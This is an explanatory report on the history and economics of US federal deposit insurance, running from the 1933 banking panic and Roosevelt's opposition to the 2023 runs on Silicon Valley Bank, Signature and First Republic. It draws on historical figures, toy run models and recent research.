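Federal deposit insurance took effect on 1 January 1934. American bank failures fell from thousands a year to a few dozen and stayed rare for decades. But the runs had stopped nine months before insurance began, and by the time it began the government had also closed, examined and refinanced thousands of banks, so the dates alone don't establish that insurance caused the decline.

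### A law the president did not want

The FDIC's history gives these figures for commercial banks that suspended business:

| Year | Suspensions | Depositors' losses ($ million) | Losses as a share of all commercial bank deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–29, yearly average | 635 | 63 | 0.17% |
| 1930 | 1,350 | 237 | 0.57% |
| 1931 | 2,293 | 390 | 1.01% |
| 1932 | 1,453 | 168 | 0.57% |
| 1933 | 4,000 | 540 | 2.15% |

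The bank failures of the 1920s caused little alarm because most of the banks were small and rural, and many had a reputation for bad management. The trouble reached New York in December 1930, when the Bank of United States, a large private bank despite its name, collapsed. The economist Milton Friedman later called it a "perfectly good bank" that a run had destroyed. *Bank Failures*, a 2026 review by Correia and colleagues, cites later scholars who found heavy property lending, loans to insiders and fraud at the bank. Examiners had known about these problems well before it failed.

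The final panic began in Michigan, where the governor closed the state's banks on 14 February 1933 to save one Detroit trust company. People in other states took this as a reason to withdraw their own money. By 4 March, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. Visitors to the inauguration found notices in their hotel rooms warning that cheques on out-of-town banks would not be accepted.

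Members of Congress had made 150 proposals for deposit insurance or guarantees since 1886, according to the FDIC's fifty-year history. Opponents in 1933 included Roosevelt, his Treasury secretary and Senator Carter Glass, the main author of the Senate's banking bill. The president of the American Bankers Association called the idea "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". Critics pointed to the failed state guarantee funds and argued that insurance would be expensive and would remove the penalty for managing a bank badly.

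In an essay for the Cato Institute, the economist George Selgin describes how hard Roosevelt fought deposit insurance. In a private letter of October 1932, Roosevelt predicted that insurance would make bankers and depositors careless and drain the Treasury. His predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had held similar views but changed his mind in the last days of the panic and asked the Federal Reserve Board about a federal guarantee. The Board preferred to close the banks. In June 1933, Roosevelt threatened to veto any banking bill that included insurance. Glass and Henry Steagall, the Alabama congressman behind the House bill, knew that the reform would fail without insurance, so they kept it in the bill despite the threat. Roosevelt signed the Banking Act on 16 June.

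An amendment by Senator Arthur Vandenberg brought the start of deposit insurance forward to 1 January 1934, when a temporary fund began covering each depositor up to $2,500. Congress raised the limit to $5,000 from 1 July. If the fund ran out of money, the Treasury had to make up the difference. Ohio's private deposit insurer could not count on the same support from its state in 1985. The original permanent plan would have covered the first $10,000 in full and part of anything above that. Congress postponed it twice and in 1935 replaced it with permanent cover of $5,000.

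### The first eight years

The first insured bank to fail was the Fondulac State Bank in East Peoria, Illinois, which the state closed in May 1934. One of its depositors, Lydia Lobsiger, received the first federal insurance payment, a cheque for $1,250 dated 3 July. According to the FDIC, nine insured banks failed that year, compared with more than 9,000 bank failures in the previous four years. The FDIC handled 370 failures from 1934 to 1941, about 46 a year. Most of these banks were small, and the insurance losses came to nearly $23 million.

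Comparing nine failures with 9,000 makes deposit insurance look more effective than it was. Another 52 banks that were licensed to operate but had no insurance also failed in 1934. More than 900 others, which had never received a licence to reopen after the panic, went into receivership or liquidation that year.

Insured banks failed far less often than uninsured ones in 1934. At the start of the year, about 13,000 commercial banks had insurance and roughly 1,400 did not. Based on those counts, about one insured bank in 1,400 failed that year, compared with one uninsured bank in 28. But the FDIC accepted every bank it found solvent and turned away 12% of the state banks that applied, so the uninsured group included banks that its examiners expected to fail. The gap is partly a result of the examiners' judgement, so it can't be used to measure how much insurance protected a bank.

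The FDIC's history mentions that there were still occasional local runs on banks whose solvency people doubted. Some began because examiners had stayed at a bank longer than usual and depositors took this as a bad sign, usually wrongly. Insured depositors may still have had a reason to run, because payment was slow. Lobsiger's cheque came more than a month after her bank had closed, and anyone with rent to pay would rather have withdrawn the money before it closed.

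### The runs stopped in March 1933

Roosevelt closed every bank in the country from 6 March 1933 and began reopening them on 13 March. The amount of cash outside the Federal Reserve and the Treasury shows how people reacted:

| Date in 1933 | Currency in circulation ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 8 February | 5.47 |
| 8 March | 7.25 |
| 29 March | 6.07 |
| 14 June | 5.44 |

By the end of March 1933, people had redeposited two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn during the panic. They had redeposited the rest by 14 June, two days before Roosevelt signed the law that created deposit insurance. Insurance therefore cannot have ended the panic, unless people were already counting on the law, which Roosevelt opposed.

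In a radio address on the eve of the reopening, Roosevelt told Americans that their money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) argues that people believed this because the government had in effect guaranteed all deposits in the banks it reopened. A law of 9 March let the Federal Reserve issue new currency against any asset a bank owned. It also let the RFC, the federal agency that lent to banks, buy shares in banks that needed capital. Two days later, Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses the regional Reserve Banks made on emergency loans.

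If Silber is right, the Federal Reserve could no longer refuse to lend. The directors of the New York Reserve Bank saw it that way. Their minutes for 10 March record that the Reserve Banks "become in effect guarantors of the deposits of the reopened banks". The *New York Times* reported a similar view among bankers on the morning of the reopening. This implied guarantee had no cap, so it also protected large depositors, whom the later insurance would cover only in part.

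Silber also points to the stock market, where the Dow Jones index rose 15.34% on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure. He calculates that a rise that large over the eight trading days involved was just too big to be chance. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore attribute the market's recovery to Roosevelt's later decision to let the dollar fall, and play down the reopening. The returning cash is better evidence than the share prices because it came from the depositors who had run on the banks.

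It is less clear that those people knew of any guarantee. Roosevelt's promise to the Reserve Banks was private, and most Americans did not read the *New York Times*. When reporters asked about a guarantee on 8 March, Roosevelt told them off the record that there would be none. Silber argues that bankers and business leaders understood the new arrangement and the public followed their lead. That is plausible, but the public may simply have trusted the president, or his claim that the Treasury would reopen only sound banks. That claim was weaker than it sounded, because nobody could properly examine thousands of banks in a week. The Treasury had also told banks to refuse withdrawals they believed were for hoarding, which made a new run harder to start.

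Among the reopened banks, depositors favoured those that had reopened early and, in New York, those that kept their accounts out of the newspapers. Neither preference should have existed if everyone had believed in a full guarantee. The New York preference faded only when insurance began, which suggests that the explicit promise reassured people who had still been choosing carefully between banks. The stigma of reopening late lasted much longer.

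Selgin calls the March measures stopgaps that could not persuade people to return all their hoarded cash, and the longer record partly supports him. In July 1933 people still held roughly $1.1 billion more currency than the approximately $4.2 billion in circulation in March 1930, before the first wave of failures. Steagall and Vandenberg both argued that insurance would bring such money back and get banks lending again. Deposits at licensed commercial banks rose by $7.2 billion, or 22%, in 1934. But even if all the extra cash had come back that year, it would have accounted directly for only about 15% of the increase.

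### Fewer weak banks and more capital

Many of the banks most likely to fail in 1934 had already closed. When the government's first round of licensing ended on 12 April 1933, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed. About 4,000 of the banks that shut in early 1933 never reopened. That autumn, the FDIC examined almost 8,000 state-chartered banks in three months to decide which to insure.

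The government then rebuilt the capital of the banks it had admitted. The FDIC wanted each bank to have sound capital, after writing off bad assets, of at least 10% of its deposits. The small bank at the start of this report, with capital of 8 and deposits of 92, would have fallen just short. Among the state banks outside the Federal Reserve System that the FDIC admitted, the share below the standard fell from 35% to 13% by the end of 1934, and the share with less than half the required capital fell from 20% to 3%. These banks also wrote off bad assets equal to a fifth of their capital that year, and the RFC supplied most of the money to replace the lost capital.

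The economy was also recovering, with real output growing by an average of 9.5% a year from 1933 to 1937. The *Annual Report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for 1939* adds that a heavy inflow of gold had left the banks with huge spare reserves. Bankers who had survived the Depression were also cautious. By 1937, cash and government securities made up about 52% of banks' assets, more than twice the share in 1929, so a typical bank could have paid out half its deposits without selling any loans.

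In its report for 1934, the FDIC attributed the low number of bank failures mainly to causes other than deposit insurance, though it had an incentive to claim credit. It cited government money for the banks, the closure of weak banks in 1933 and better business conditions. It warned that failures would not stay so low.

The recession of 1937–38 put the new arrangements under strain. Time reported that business had fallen as far in six months as in the whole year after the 1929 crash. In 1930, a slump of that size had come with 1,350 bank suspensions. Failures almost doubled in the second half of 1937, but the annual total stayed far below the 1930 figure through 1941. Although the two slumps were similar, comparing them does not isolate the effect of insurance, because the banks of 1937 also had far more cash and government bonds.

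The closing of weak banks in 1933 cannot explain why no more than five banks failed in any year of the 1950s. Insurance was still in force, but so were strict supervision and limits on the interest banks could pay to attract deposits. Bankers also remained cautious, and recessions were short and mild.

### Canada without insurance

Canada had no deposit insurance until 1967, and by then no Canadian commercial bank had failed since 1923. Selgin emphasizes this in his essay for the Cato Institute and lists a dozen other countries, including Britain, Australia and Sweden, that had neither deposit insurance nor a banking crisis in the 1930s. Until the 1960s, only the United States and Czechoslovakia insured deposits nationally.

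Selgin's explanation is that American banks were unusually fragile. Most had a single office, because state laws restricted branches, so a bank in a wheat county depended on wheat. Suppose a local slump wipes out a fifth of the loans at the small bank with 90 in loans and 8 in capital. It loses 18 and is insolvent. If ten such banks in different regions were branches of one bank, the combined bank would have 80 in capital and would survive the same loss comfortably.

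Branch banking and insurance were therefore rival remedies. Glass wanted more branch banking, but Steagall opposed it and said openly that he meant his bill to preserve small independent banks. On this view, insurance let the country keep a weak kind of bank that it should have replaced.

The Canadian record is strong evidence that a banking system can avoid runs without an explicit guarantee, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened in the United States, which had more than 14,000 separate banks in 1934 and could not have merged them quickly. Selgin acknowledges that France and Belgium suffered crises despite having banks with large branch networks, though such systems were generally more stable. Branches make a bank less likely to become insolvent but, unlike insurance, leave a solvent bank open to a run. If people in countries with a few big banks expected the government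 to rescue any of them, as Americans may have done in March 1933, those countries had something close to a guarantee without a law.

### The failures that runs could have caused

Whether insurance could have prevented most of the earlier failures depends on how many resulted from runs. In *Failing Banks* (2024), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, Correia, Luck and Verner compared failures before and after 1934. They used the balance sheets of about 37,000 banks, more than 5,000 of which failed, rather than their newspaper database, which lists runs only up to 1934. The balance sheets cover national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024.

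For each failure with suitable records, the researchers measured how much deposits fell between the bank's last regular financial statement and its closure. Failing banks lost an average of 13% of their deposits in that interval before the FDIC existed and 2% afterwards. In their later review, Correia and colleagues put the pre-FDIC average at 14% and report that a quarter of those earlier failures involved losses above 20%. They define a run as any fall of more than 7.5% and find that nearly three-fifths of the failures from 1880 to 1934 involved one.

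In other respects, the failing banks of the two eras looked much alike. Their bad loans grew and their capital shrank for years, and they relied increasingly on more expensive funding. A simple statistical model, given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, could identify the failing bank 86% of the time before the FDIC and 90–95% afterwards. Failures with runs were about as predictable as failures without them.

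The sums that receivers recovered also suggest that most banks that failed after a run were already unsound. Before the FDIC, a failed bank's assets brought in only about half their book value, which covered 75% of its debts on average. At banks that had suffered a run, recoveries covered 72% of debts. If runs had mostly ruined sound banks, recoveries should have been higher after runs than after other failures.

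Some of the shortfall may have come from the closure itself. Runs on solvent banks account for less than 8% of failures before the FDIC if closing a bank destroys none of its value, and for 22% if it destroys a fifth, which is close to the range from the newspaper study. *Why Banks Fail* (Clifford 2025), a summary for the Richmond Fed, gives only the lower figure, which rests on an assumption that the researchers themselves call extreme. The true share is probably between the two figures.

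Federal examiners at the time blamed runs or a shortage of cash for less than 2% of the failures they classified. Liberty Street Economics' *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024) notes that their classifications are missing for all of 1932 and 1933, when the panic was at its worst. This gap weakens the figure as evidence that runs caused few failures.

Even the 22% estimate leaves most of the fall in bank suspensions after 1934 unexplained. Silber cites Federal Reserve figures of 1,699 suspensions a year from 1930 to 1932 and 45 a year from 1934 to 1940. If insurance had prevented 22% of the earlier suspensions and nothing else had changed, about 1,325 a year would have remained.

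This calculation leaves out the damage that a run on one bank does to others. The FDIC's history describes banks in 1930 calling in loans and selling assets to raise cash, which pushed down prices and left less cash in their communities. A bank made insolvent by those falling prices would have repaid a low share of its deposits. It would therefore count as fundamentally insolvent in the recovery figures, even though a guarantee that stopped the first runs might have saved it.

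There is some evidence that this happened. Correia and colleagues report more failures at the height of the Depression than the banks' earlier condition would predict. They also describe a study by Gary Richardson and William Troost of two neighbouring Federal Reserve districts. The Atlanta Reserve Bank lent generously to troubled banks, while the St. Louis one did not. Significantly fewer banks suspended operations in Atlanta's district, especially during the panic of 1930, so some of the troubled banks evidently needed only cash. The 22% figure may therefore be a reasonable upper limit for ordinary years but too low for 1930–33.

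However, preventing runs does not prevent the losses that start most crises. The review cites work by Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong on "quiet crises" in many countries, in which banks lost much of their capital but depositors did not panic. Lending and output still fell severely.

### Who closes a bank

The small bank whose borrowers have defaulted has assets of 88 and deposits of 92. Before 1934, it could stay open until its depositors noticed. They would then withdraw, and the bank would close when its cash ran out. If the government insures all the deposits, they have no reason to leave, and the bank can keep paying withdrawals out of new deposits. It is still just as insolvent, so someone other than its depositors has to close it.

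Correia and colleagues write that deposit insurance changed how banks fail. Banks still fail in the modern system, but a supervisor usually makes the decision to close them. *Failing Banks* reports that 19% of national banks failed at some point from 1863 to 1934, as did 13% of commercial banks from 1935 to 2023. The two figures cover different kinds of bank and periods of different length, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of insurance.

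The average 2% fall in deposits also understates how much uninsured depositors withdraw. The review cites research showing that insured money tends to flow into failing banks as uninsured depositors leave, so total deposits barely change.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, find that supervisors usually base the decision to close a bank on its book equity, which is its capital as recorded in its accounts. But supervisors also influence that number, because they can make a bank recognise losses on its loans. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks with stricter supervisors recognised more losses, were more likely to close, and closed sooner. Their failures cost the FDIC less, though strictness could also reduce lending.

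Unlike a crowd of depositors, a supervisor can close a bank in an orderly way, but a supervisor can also delay while the losses grow. Depositors had often been slow to act too. Of the banks that failed before the FDIC, 23% already had a predicted chance of failure above 20%, based on public accounts.

Insurance has not made bank failures harder to predict. One would expect this if whether a bank fails now depends more on its loans and less on what depositors expect one another to do, though better accounting may also have helped with prediction. A published forecast that a bank will fail can still hasten the failure if it prompts a supervisor to inspect the bank, but a solvent bank can survive an inspection by showing its books.

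## Why runs returned among uninsured deposits

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lost about half its deposits in three business days, although federal deposit insurance had been in force for 89 years. The insurance covered only the first $250,000 of each customer's money, and nearly all the money at SVB was above that cap. Customers with uninsured deposits had to worry about what the others would do, much as depositors did before 1934.

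### How many depositors a guarantee has to cover

In the earlier example, a bank has 100 depositors, 25 of them impatient, and pays 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Suppose an insurer guarantees the full 1.81 to some of the patient depositors and nothing to the rest. The insured depositors wait because they are sure of being paid. The best choice for the uninsured patient depositors depends on how many there are.

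| Share of patient depositors without insurance | Total withdrawals if they all run | Uninsured payoff to waiting | Payoff to withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| 40% | 55% | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 77.5% | 0.07 | 1.28 |

A run is possible only if more than about 42% of patient deposits are uninsured. The tipping point is still total withdrawals of 56.25%, which the bank reaches when 31.25 of the 75 patient depositors leave. If 40% of the patient depositors are uninsured, each of them does better to wait even if all the other uninsured depositors leave, but if 50% are uninsured, each does better to join the run.

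When fewer than 42% of patient depositors are uninsured, the insurance protects them too. Insured money stays in the bank and keeps growing, so the uninsured have no reason to withdraw early, and the insurer never has to pay. Above 42%, the bank again has two stable outcomes. If half the patient depositors are uninsured, a newspaper forecast of 25% withdrawals would be correct, but so would a forecast of 62.5%. The larger withdrawal is a run. It is smaller than a run without insurance, but it still destroys 48 units of growth and costs the insurer 28 units.

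The 42% figure is not an estimate for real banks, because it depends on this toy model's assumptions that investments double and that the early payment is 1.28. Real banks also hold assets that can lose value, which makes a run possible with fewer uninsured deposits.

### Insuring part of a deposit

Most depositors above the cap have some insurance. A company with $1 million in one account is insured for $250,000 of it. Whether this partial insurance keeps the company from running depends on what it gains by leaving its money in the bank.

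In the example, a guarantee of slightly more than 1.28 to everyone who waits would stop a run, because waiting would then always pay more than withdrawing. That is only about 71% of the promised 1.81, but waiting is far more rewarding in the example than in a real current account. If staying pays 1% more than leaving, a guarantee of 98% of the promised amount is too low. The company with $1 million gains almost nothing by leaving its money in a doubtful bank for another week, and has $750,000 at risk.

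Laboratory experiments mostly show that partial insurance helps but does not eliminate runs. Philippe Madiès (2006) found that full insurance prevented panics, while partial insurance did not reliably do so. Andrew Schotter and Tanju Yorulmazer (2009) let participants choose when to withdraw as a crisis unfolded, and found that even limited insurance made runs less severe. Oana Peia and Radu Vranceanu (2019) studied depositors who were unsure how much an insurance fund would pay them, and still saw many runs. These were small games with small stakes, and most insured all participants equally. The American system insures small depositors completely and large ones hardly at all, so the experiments are a better guide to how a company slightly above the cap would behave than to how one with $50 million on deposit would.

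### Who is above the cap

Bradley's *A Historical Perspective on Deposit Insurance Coverage* traces the insurance cap from the $2,500 adopted in 1933 to the $100,000 in force from 1980. Congress raised it in steps, including to $10,000 in 1950 and $40,000 in 1974. It raised the cap again to $250,000 during the 2008 financial crisis, at first temporarily. Consumer prices rose about 3.7-fold between 1980 and 2023, so the cap was worth roughly a third less in real terms in 2023 than in 1980.

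Few households have $250,000 in a bank account, but many businesses need more than that to operate. A company with 500 employees who each earn $5,000 a month needs $2.5 million on payday. It could spread the money over ten banks, but it would then have to manage accounts at all of them.

According to the FDIC (2023), uninsured deposits reached 46.6% of all deposits in 2021, the highest share since 1949. A small share of accounts holds these deposits, and the largest banks depend on them most.

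Money that had recently arrived was also quicker to leave. *The Dynamics of Deposit Flightiness and its Impact on Financial Stability* reports that after the Covid-19 crisis, depositors became more ready to move their money than at any earlier time on record. The paper attributes this to central banks' bond purchases, which created large reserves and put deposits in the hands of investors who would normally have kept their money outside banks. These investors care less about the convenience of a bank account and more about the interest it pays. In the paper's model, their arrival raises the risk of a panic.

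### Continental Illinois

The risk of runs by uninsured depositors was familiar long before 2023. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets, had bought oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Continental had few branches and raised most of its money in large sums from other banks and companies, many of them abroad. Deposit insurance covered only a small part of that money.

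In May 1984, rumours spread that Continental was about to fail, and large depositors began to withdraw their money. On 10 May, the federal regulator of national banks took the unusual step of publicly denying some of the rumours, but the withdrawals continued. A week later, the FDIC promised to protect all the bank's depositors and general creditors, whatever the amount. This did not fully stop the outflow, and in July the government arranged a permanent rescue in which the FDIC took most of the ownership.

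Dybvig uses this case to argue that deposit insurance removes the incentive to run only if it covers deposits in full. The regulators protected most of the uninsured deposits after the run, so they bore the cost of full insurance. But they got only part of the benefit, because the depositors had already run, not knowing they would be protected.

If a rescue is possible but not guaranteed, depositors are left uncertain, just as they are when a central bank may refuse to lend. When 70% of the toy bank's patient depositors are uninsured, one who expects the other uninsured depositors to run does better on average by waiting only if the chance of a rescue is above about 69%. A government that rescues depositors two times out of three would therefore still face runs, and would pay for most of them.

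Ohlrogge (2023), in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, shows that uninsured depositors at failed banks normally lost money until 2008 and have rarely done so since. He estimates that this change added at least $45 billion to the FDIC's costs over 15 years. Depositors in 2023 therefore had some reason to expect a rescue, but they had no guarantee of one, and many withdrew their money before learning whether it would come.

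*Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) tracks daily account balances at a bank that was heading for failure. Uninsured depositors left after bad news from the bank's regulator. Both ordinary deposit insurance and a temporary extension of it reduced the outflow.

### Losses without bad loans

Continental had made bad loans, whereas SVB's largest losses came from bonds and mortgage securities whose issuers were expected to pay in full. Suppose a bond pays 1.5% a year for ten years. It sells for 100 when new bonds pay the same, but for only about 80 when new bonds pay 4%. An owner who keeps the bond still gets every payment, but earns 1.5% while buyers of new bonds earn 4%.

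The Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose from 0.08% to 4.57% between March 2022 and March 2023. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated the resulting losses at every American bank. Banks may record loans and many bonds at their original value if they intend to keep them, so their published accounts left out much of the loss. The paper instead used the maturities that each bank reports to its regulators and the fall in market prices of Treasury bonds and mortgage securities with similar maturities.

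The average bank's assets had lost 10% of their value, and the worst-hit 5% of banks had lost about 20% or more. Losses across the banking system totaled $2.2 trillion, roughly equal to the banks' combined capital. This estimate may be too low because it revalues only 72% of bank assets and leaves the rest at book value.

SVB stood out for its reliance on uninsured deposits, which funded 78% of its assets. Only 1% of banks had a higher share. Its losses were less unusual, since about 500 banks, a tenth of the total, had larger ones. A tenth of banks also had less capital.

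### A run on a bank that can sell everything

In the standard model, a run is dangerous because a bank cannot quickly turn its loans into cash at a fair price. But Jiang and colleagues put cash and securities at 62% of SVB's assets, and the bank could sell most of those in a deep market at any time. They built a model to explain how a bank with such liquid assets can still have a run equilibrium.

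One explanation is that deposits are valuable to a bank's owners because many customers accept less interest than the market pays. This cheap funding becomes more valuable when market rates rise, which partly offsets the fall in the price of the bank's bonds, but only for as long as the customers stay.

Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of 100 and owes depositors 90, of which 60 is uninsured. After interest rates rise, it can sell its assets for 86, with no discount for selling quickly. Cheap funding from deposits is worth 10 cents to the bank for each dollar that stays.

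| | Everyone stays | The uninsured leave |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at market prices | 86 | 26 |
| Value of cheap funding | 9 | 3 |
| Deposits owed | 90 | 30 |
| What is left for the owners | 5 | −1 |

The bank is worth 5 if depositors expect one another to stay, and it is insolvent if they expect one another to leave. If regulators closed it after the run, it would have 26 to repay 30. An uninsured depositor who had stayed would get about 87 cents on the dollar, so it makes sense to leave if the others do. Before rates rose, the same bank had assets of 100 and was worth 10 no matter who left, so nobody had a reason to run.

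With these numbers, a run ruins the bank only if depositors withdraw more than 50 of the 90 in deposits. If only 30 were uninsured, the bank would still be worth 2 after uninsured depositors had withdrawn everything. This is why the share of uninsured funding matters so much in the model, along with the size of the losses and the amount of capital.

A guarantee for every depositor would remove this run equilibrium, but it would not stop customers from leaving for a bank that paid more interest. If enough of them left, the invented bank would slowly become insolvent without a panic. It is more vulnerable in this way than the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model, where patient depositors who feel safe have no reason to leave.

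Jiang and colleagues conclude that many American banks would have been vulnerable to self-fulfilling runs if the government had not acted. They do not say how likely the runs were. They point out that nobody has a good theory of which sunspot will set off a run, and that only a few of the banks they flagged had failed by early 2024. Their measures are best read as identifying banks where a run could have succeeded.

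### March 2023, day by day

On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, Silvergate, an $11 billion bank that served cryptocurrency firms, announced that it would close. It had been losing deposits since the exchange FTX went bankrupt the previous November. The same evening, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss to meet withdrawals and would raise about $2 billion from investors to cover the loss.

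SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Many shared the same investors and followed the same people online. The announcement was true and SVB meant it to reassure them, but they learned from it that the bank had losses and needed money. SVB's share price had dropped more than 60% by the close of trading on Thursday. California's bank regulator put that day's withdrawals at $42 billion. Customers had asked to withdraw far more on Friday, but the regulator closed the bank that morning and handed it to the FDIC.

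At first, the FDIC offered only what the law provided for. Insured customers would have their money by Monday. Uninsured customers would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest, whose value would depend on how much the bank's assets brought in. Over the weekend, thousands of companies did not know whether they could pay their staff.

Customers of other banks could see this too. Signature Bank in New York, with more than $100 billion in assets and some cryptocurrency customers, lost deposits rapidly on Friday. The state regulator closed it on Sunday.

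That evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all depositors at SVB and Signature would get their money in full. The law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, which usually rules out paying uninsured depositors. An exception allows a more expensive method if the cheapest one would seriously harm the economy or the financial system. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave six grounds for recommending the exception, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

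The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to any bank against government bonds at their face value rather than their market price. The hypothetical bank above could have borrowed 100 against bonds worth 86. Such a loan spares a bank from selling its bonds at a loss, but the bank still has to pay interest on the loan.

The promise did not cover uninsured depositors at other banks. On Monday 13 March, customers of First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy clients, withdrew huge amounts of money. On Thursday, eleven large banks agreed to deposit $30 billion there as a show of confidence. Regulators closed First Republic on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase.

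### Other banks that had runs

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond, looked for runs in confidential records of payments between banks, which cover every American bank and show the time of each payment. The Daily Hodl's *Bank Runs Hit 22 US Lenders in 2023* (2024) reports their main finding, that 22 banks had runs on 10 and 13 March. Some had outflows of as much as 10% of their assets in a day, mostly through a few large payments by institutions. Most of these banks survived, so a list of failures would miss them.

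Kitco (2023) reports that the New York Fed found that banks with up to $100 billion in assets were relatively unaffected and that deposits at the smallest banks hardly changed. Smaller banks tend to have more insured deposits, which fits the idea that insured money protects a bank, though they also attracted less attention.

Much of the money went to the biggest banks. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024), in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023*, found that deposits at large banks grew faster in the worst weeks even though those banks did not raise their interest rates. The difference remained after they controlled for each bank's losses and uninsured funding. At the banks that regulators consider most important to the world's financial system, uninsured deposits grew faster than at other large banks, while insured deposits grew more slowly. Many uninsured depositors probably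 moved their money because they assumed the government would never let customers of such a bank lose money, a guarantee their own bank lacked.

### Who ran

Three years after the three banks failed, FDIC staff published *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (Chu, Frazier and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of account records showing what each customer did each day. The analysis focuses especially on "top depositors", the largest 0.5% of customers at each bank. The table's figures are from the study, as reported by American Banker's *FDIC* and by Banking Dive.

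| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 76% | 74% |
| Smallest balance of a top depositor | $49 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| Top depositors' share of deposits | 39% | 62% | 50% |
| Share of top depositors who ran | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| Deposits lost, 9–14 March | 50% | 50% | 47% |

In 2023, a bank lost more than 20% of its deposits on some days. Home State in Ohio, whose collapse in 1985 brought down a private insurance fund, took a week to lose nearly a quarter of its insured deposits. Depositors in 2023 could withdraw their money without queuing. BID Daily Newsletter's *What the FDIC's New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026) reports that wire transfers accounted for 87% of SVB's net deposit loss of $89.9 billion and 65% of First Republic's $62.4 billion. First Republic's net loss would have been about $92 billion without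 the $30 billion it received from other banks.

Insured households mostly stayed. American Banker reports that fully insured retail deposits rose by 46% at SVB and 8% at First Republic between 7 and 17 March. At Signature they rose, then fell back to about their starting level. This is strong evidence that the guarantee works for the people it was designed for, since they read the same news about the same banks as uninsured depositors did. But 23% of the smallest fifth of SVB's depositors had left by 17 March, according to BID Daily Newsletter.

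Customers with more than three-quarters of their money above the insurance cap were much more likely to run than others. Customers who had banked there for years or had several accounts were somewhat less likely to run, but these ties made much less difference than being uninsured or a very large depositor.

Size mattered even among customers with similar cover. A customer with $49 million has insurance for about half a per cent of it, so nearly all the largest customers were almost wholly uninsured. It is not surprising that, among uninsured customers, those with the most to lose and with staff to watch the news moved their money first. The study's comparison of large and small uninsured customers is weak evidence of what the large ones would have done with full insurance, so American Banker goes too far in concluding that size and sophistication counted for more than insurance.

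### Insured money that left anyway

Two of the study's findings are harder to fit into the theory. One is that some businesses withdrew money that was probably insured, such as money in the accounts where mortgage companies hold homeowners' payments for property tax and house insurance. Each homeowner's share counts separately towards the deposit insurance cap, so an account with many millions in it can be fully insured.

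The most likely explanation is that the mortgage company decides where to keep the money, even though the insurance covers the homeowner. The company has to pay thousands of tax bills on time, and even a short delay while the FDIC worked out who owned the money would be a serious problem. Companies with payrolls to meet had the same worry. In the study, businesses that ran usually emptied their operating accounts.

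Regulators had long treated business accounts as stable, but *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*, by Graham, points out that these accounts fell by between 36% and 60% in ten days at the three banks. Meanwhile, brokered certificates of deposit, which savers buy through an intermediary and which regulators distrust, increased. Graham, who works for a firm that advises banks, attributes this to the certificates being fully insured. Insurance must be part of the explanation, but savers also usually cannot cash in these certificates before they mature, so the money already in them could not have left.

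The study also found that customers kept withdrawing from SVB and Signature after the government had guaranteed all their deposits. SVB's customers took out $42 billion on 9 March, less than half of the bank's eventual net loss of deposits, so a large part of the rest probably left after the guarantee was announced on 12 March. The study's explanation, quoted in Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*, is that customers did not know how and when the two banks would leave government control. It adds that outflows might have been greater without the guarantee.

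This account seems reasonable, and it reveals a limit of the model. In the model, patient depositors earn more by staying once they feel safe. A company with a guaranteed current account at a failed bank loses nothing whether it stays or leaves, but it needs a bank that will still exist next month, so it leaves. The same thing had happened at Continental in 1984. A guarantee announced after a bank has failed can protect its customers from loss, but we can't tell from it whether the same promise would have prevented the run.

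### Twitter

SVB's customers could see one another withdrawing money. J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues collected Twitter (now X) posts about banks for *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023). Banks that were discussed more before the crisis lost more of their stock-market value during it, even compared with banks that had similar losses and uninsured funding. The effect was strongest at banks with both high losses and high uninsured funding.

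During the run, heavy discussion of a bank was followed within the hour by falls in its share price. Negative posts had a larger effect if they used words related to contagion or came from members of the start-up community, many of whom were probably depositors.

A post by a well-known investor that others visibly repeat is close to the public signal that the theory of runs requires. But the study mostly measures share prices, which can fall for reasons other than a run, and people may have posted more about banks that were already in trouble. The comparison with earlier Twitter activity reduces the second problem but does not eliminate it. Silvergate's and SVB's announcements would have reached large depositors quickly by telephone and email even without Twitter.

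### Panic or justified flight

SVB's uninsured depositors had good reason to worry about the bank's finances. At the end of 2022, its unrecognized loss on bonds it planned to hold to maturity was about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. Kitco reported in May 2023 that the insurance fund had absorbed at least $16 billion of losses from the March failures. Without the rescue, uninsured depositors would have borne most of those losses. The depositors who withdrew on Thursday were not acting on a false rumour, and in that respect they were more like the depositors at Clovis in 1924 than those at Merton's Last National Bank.

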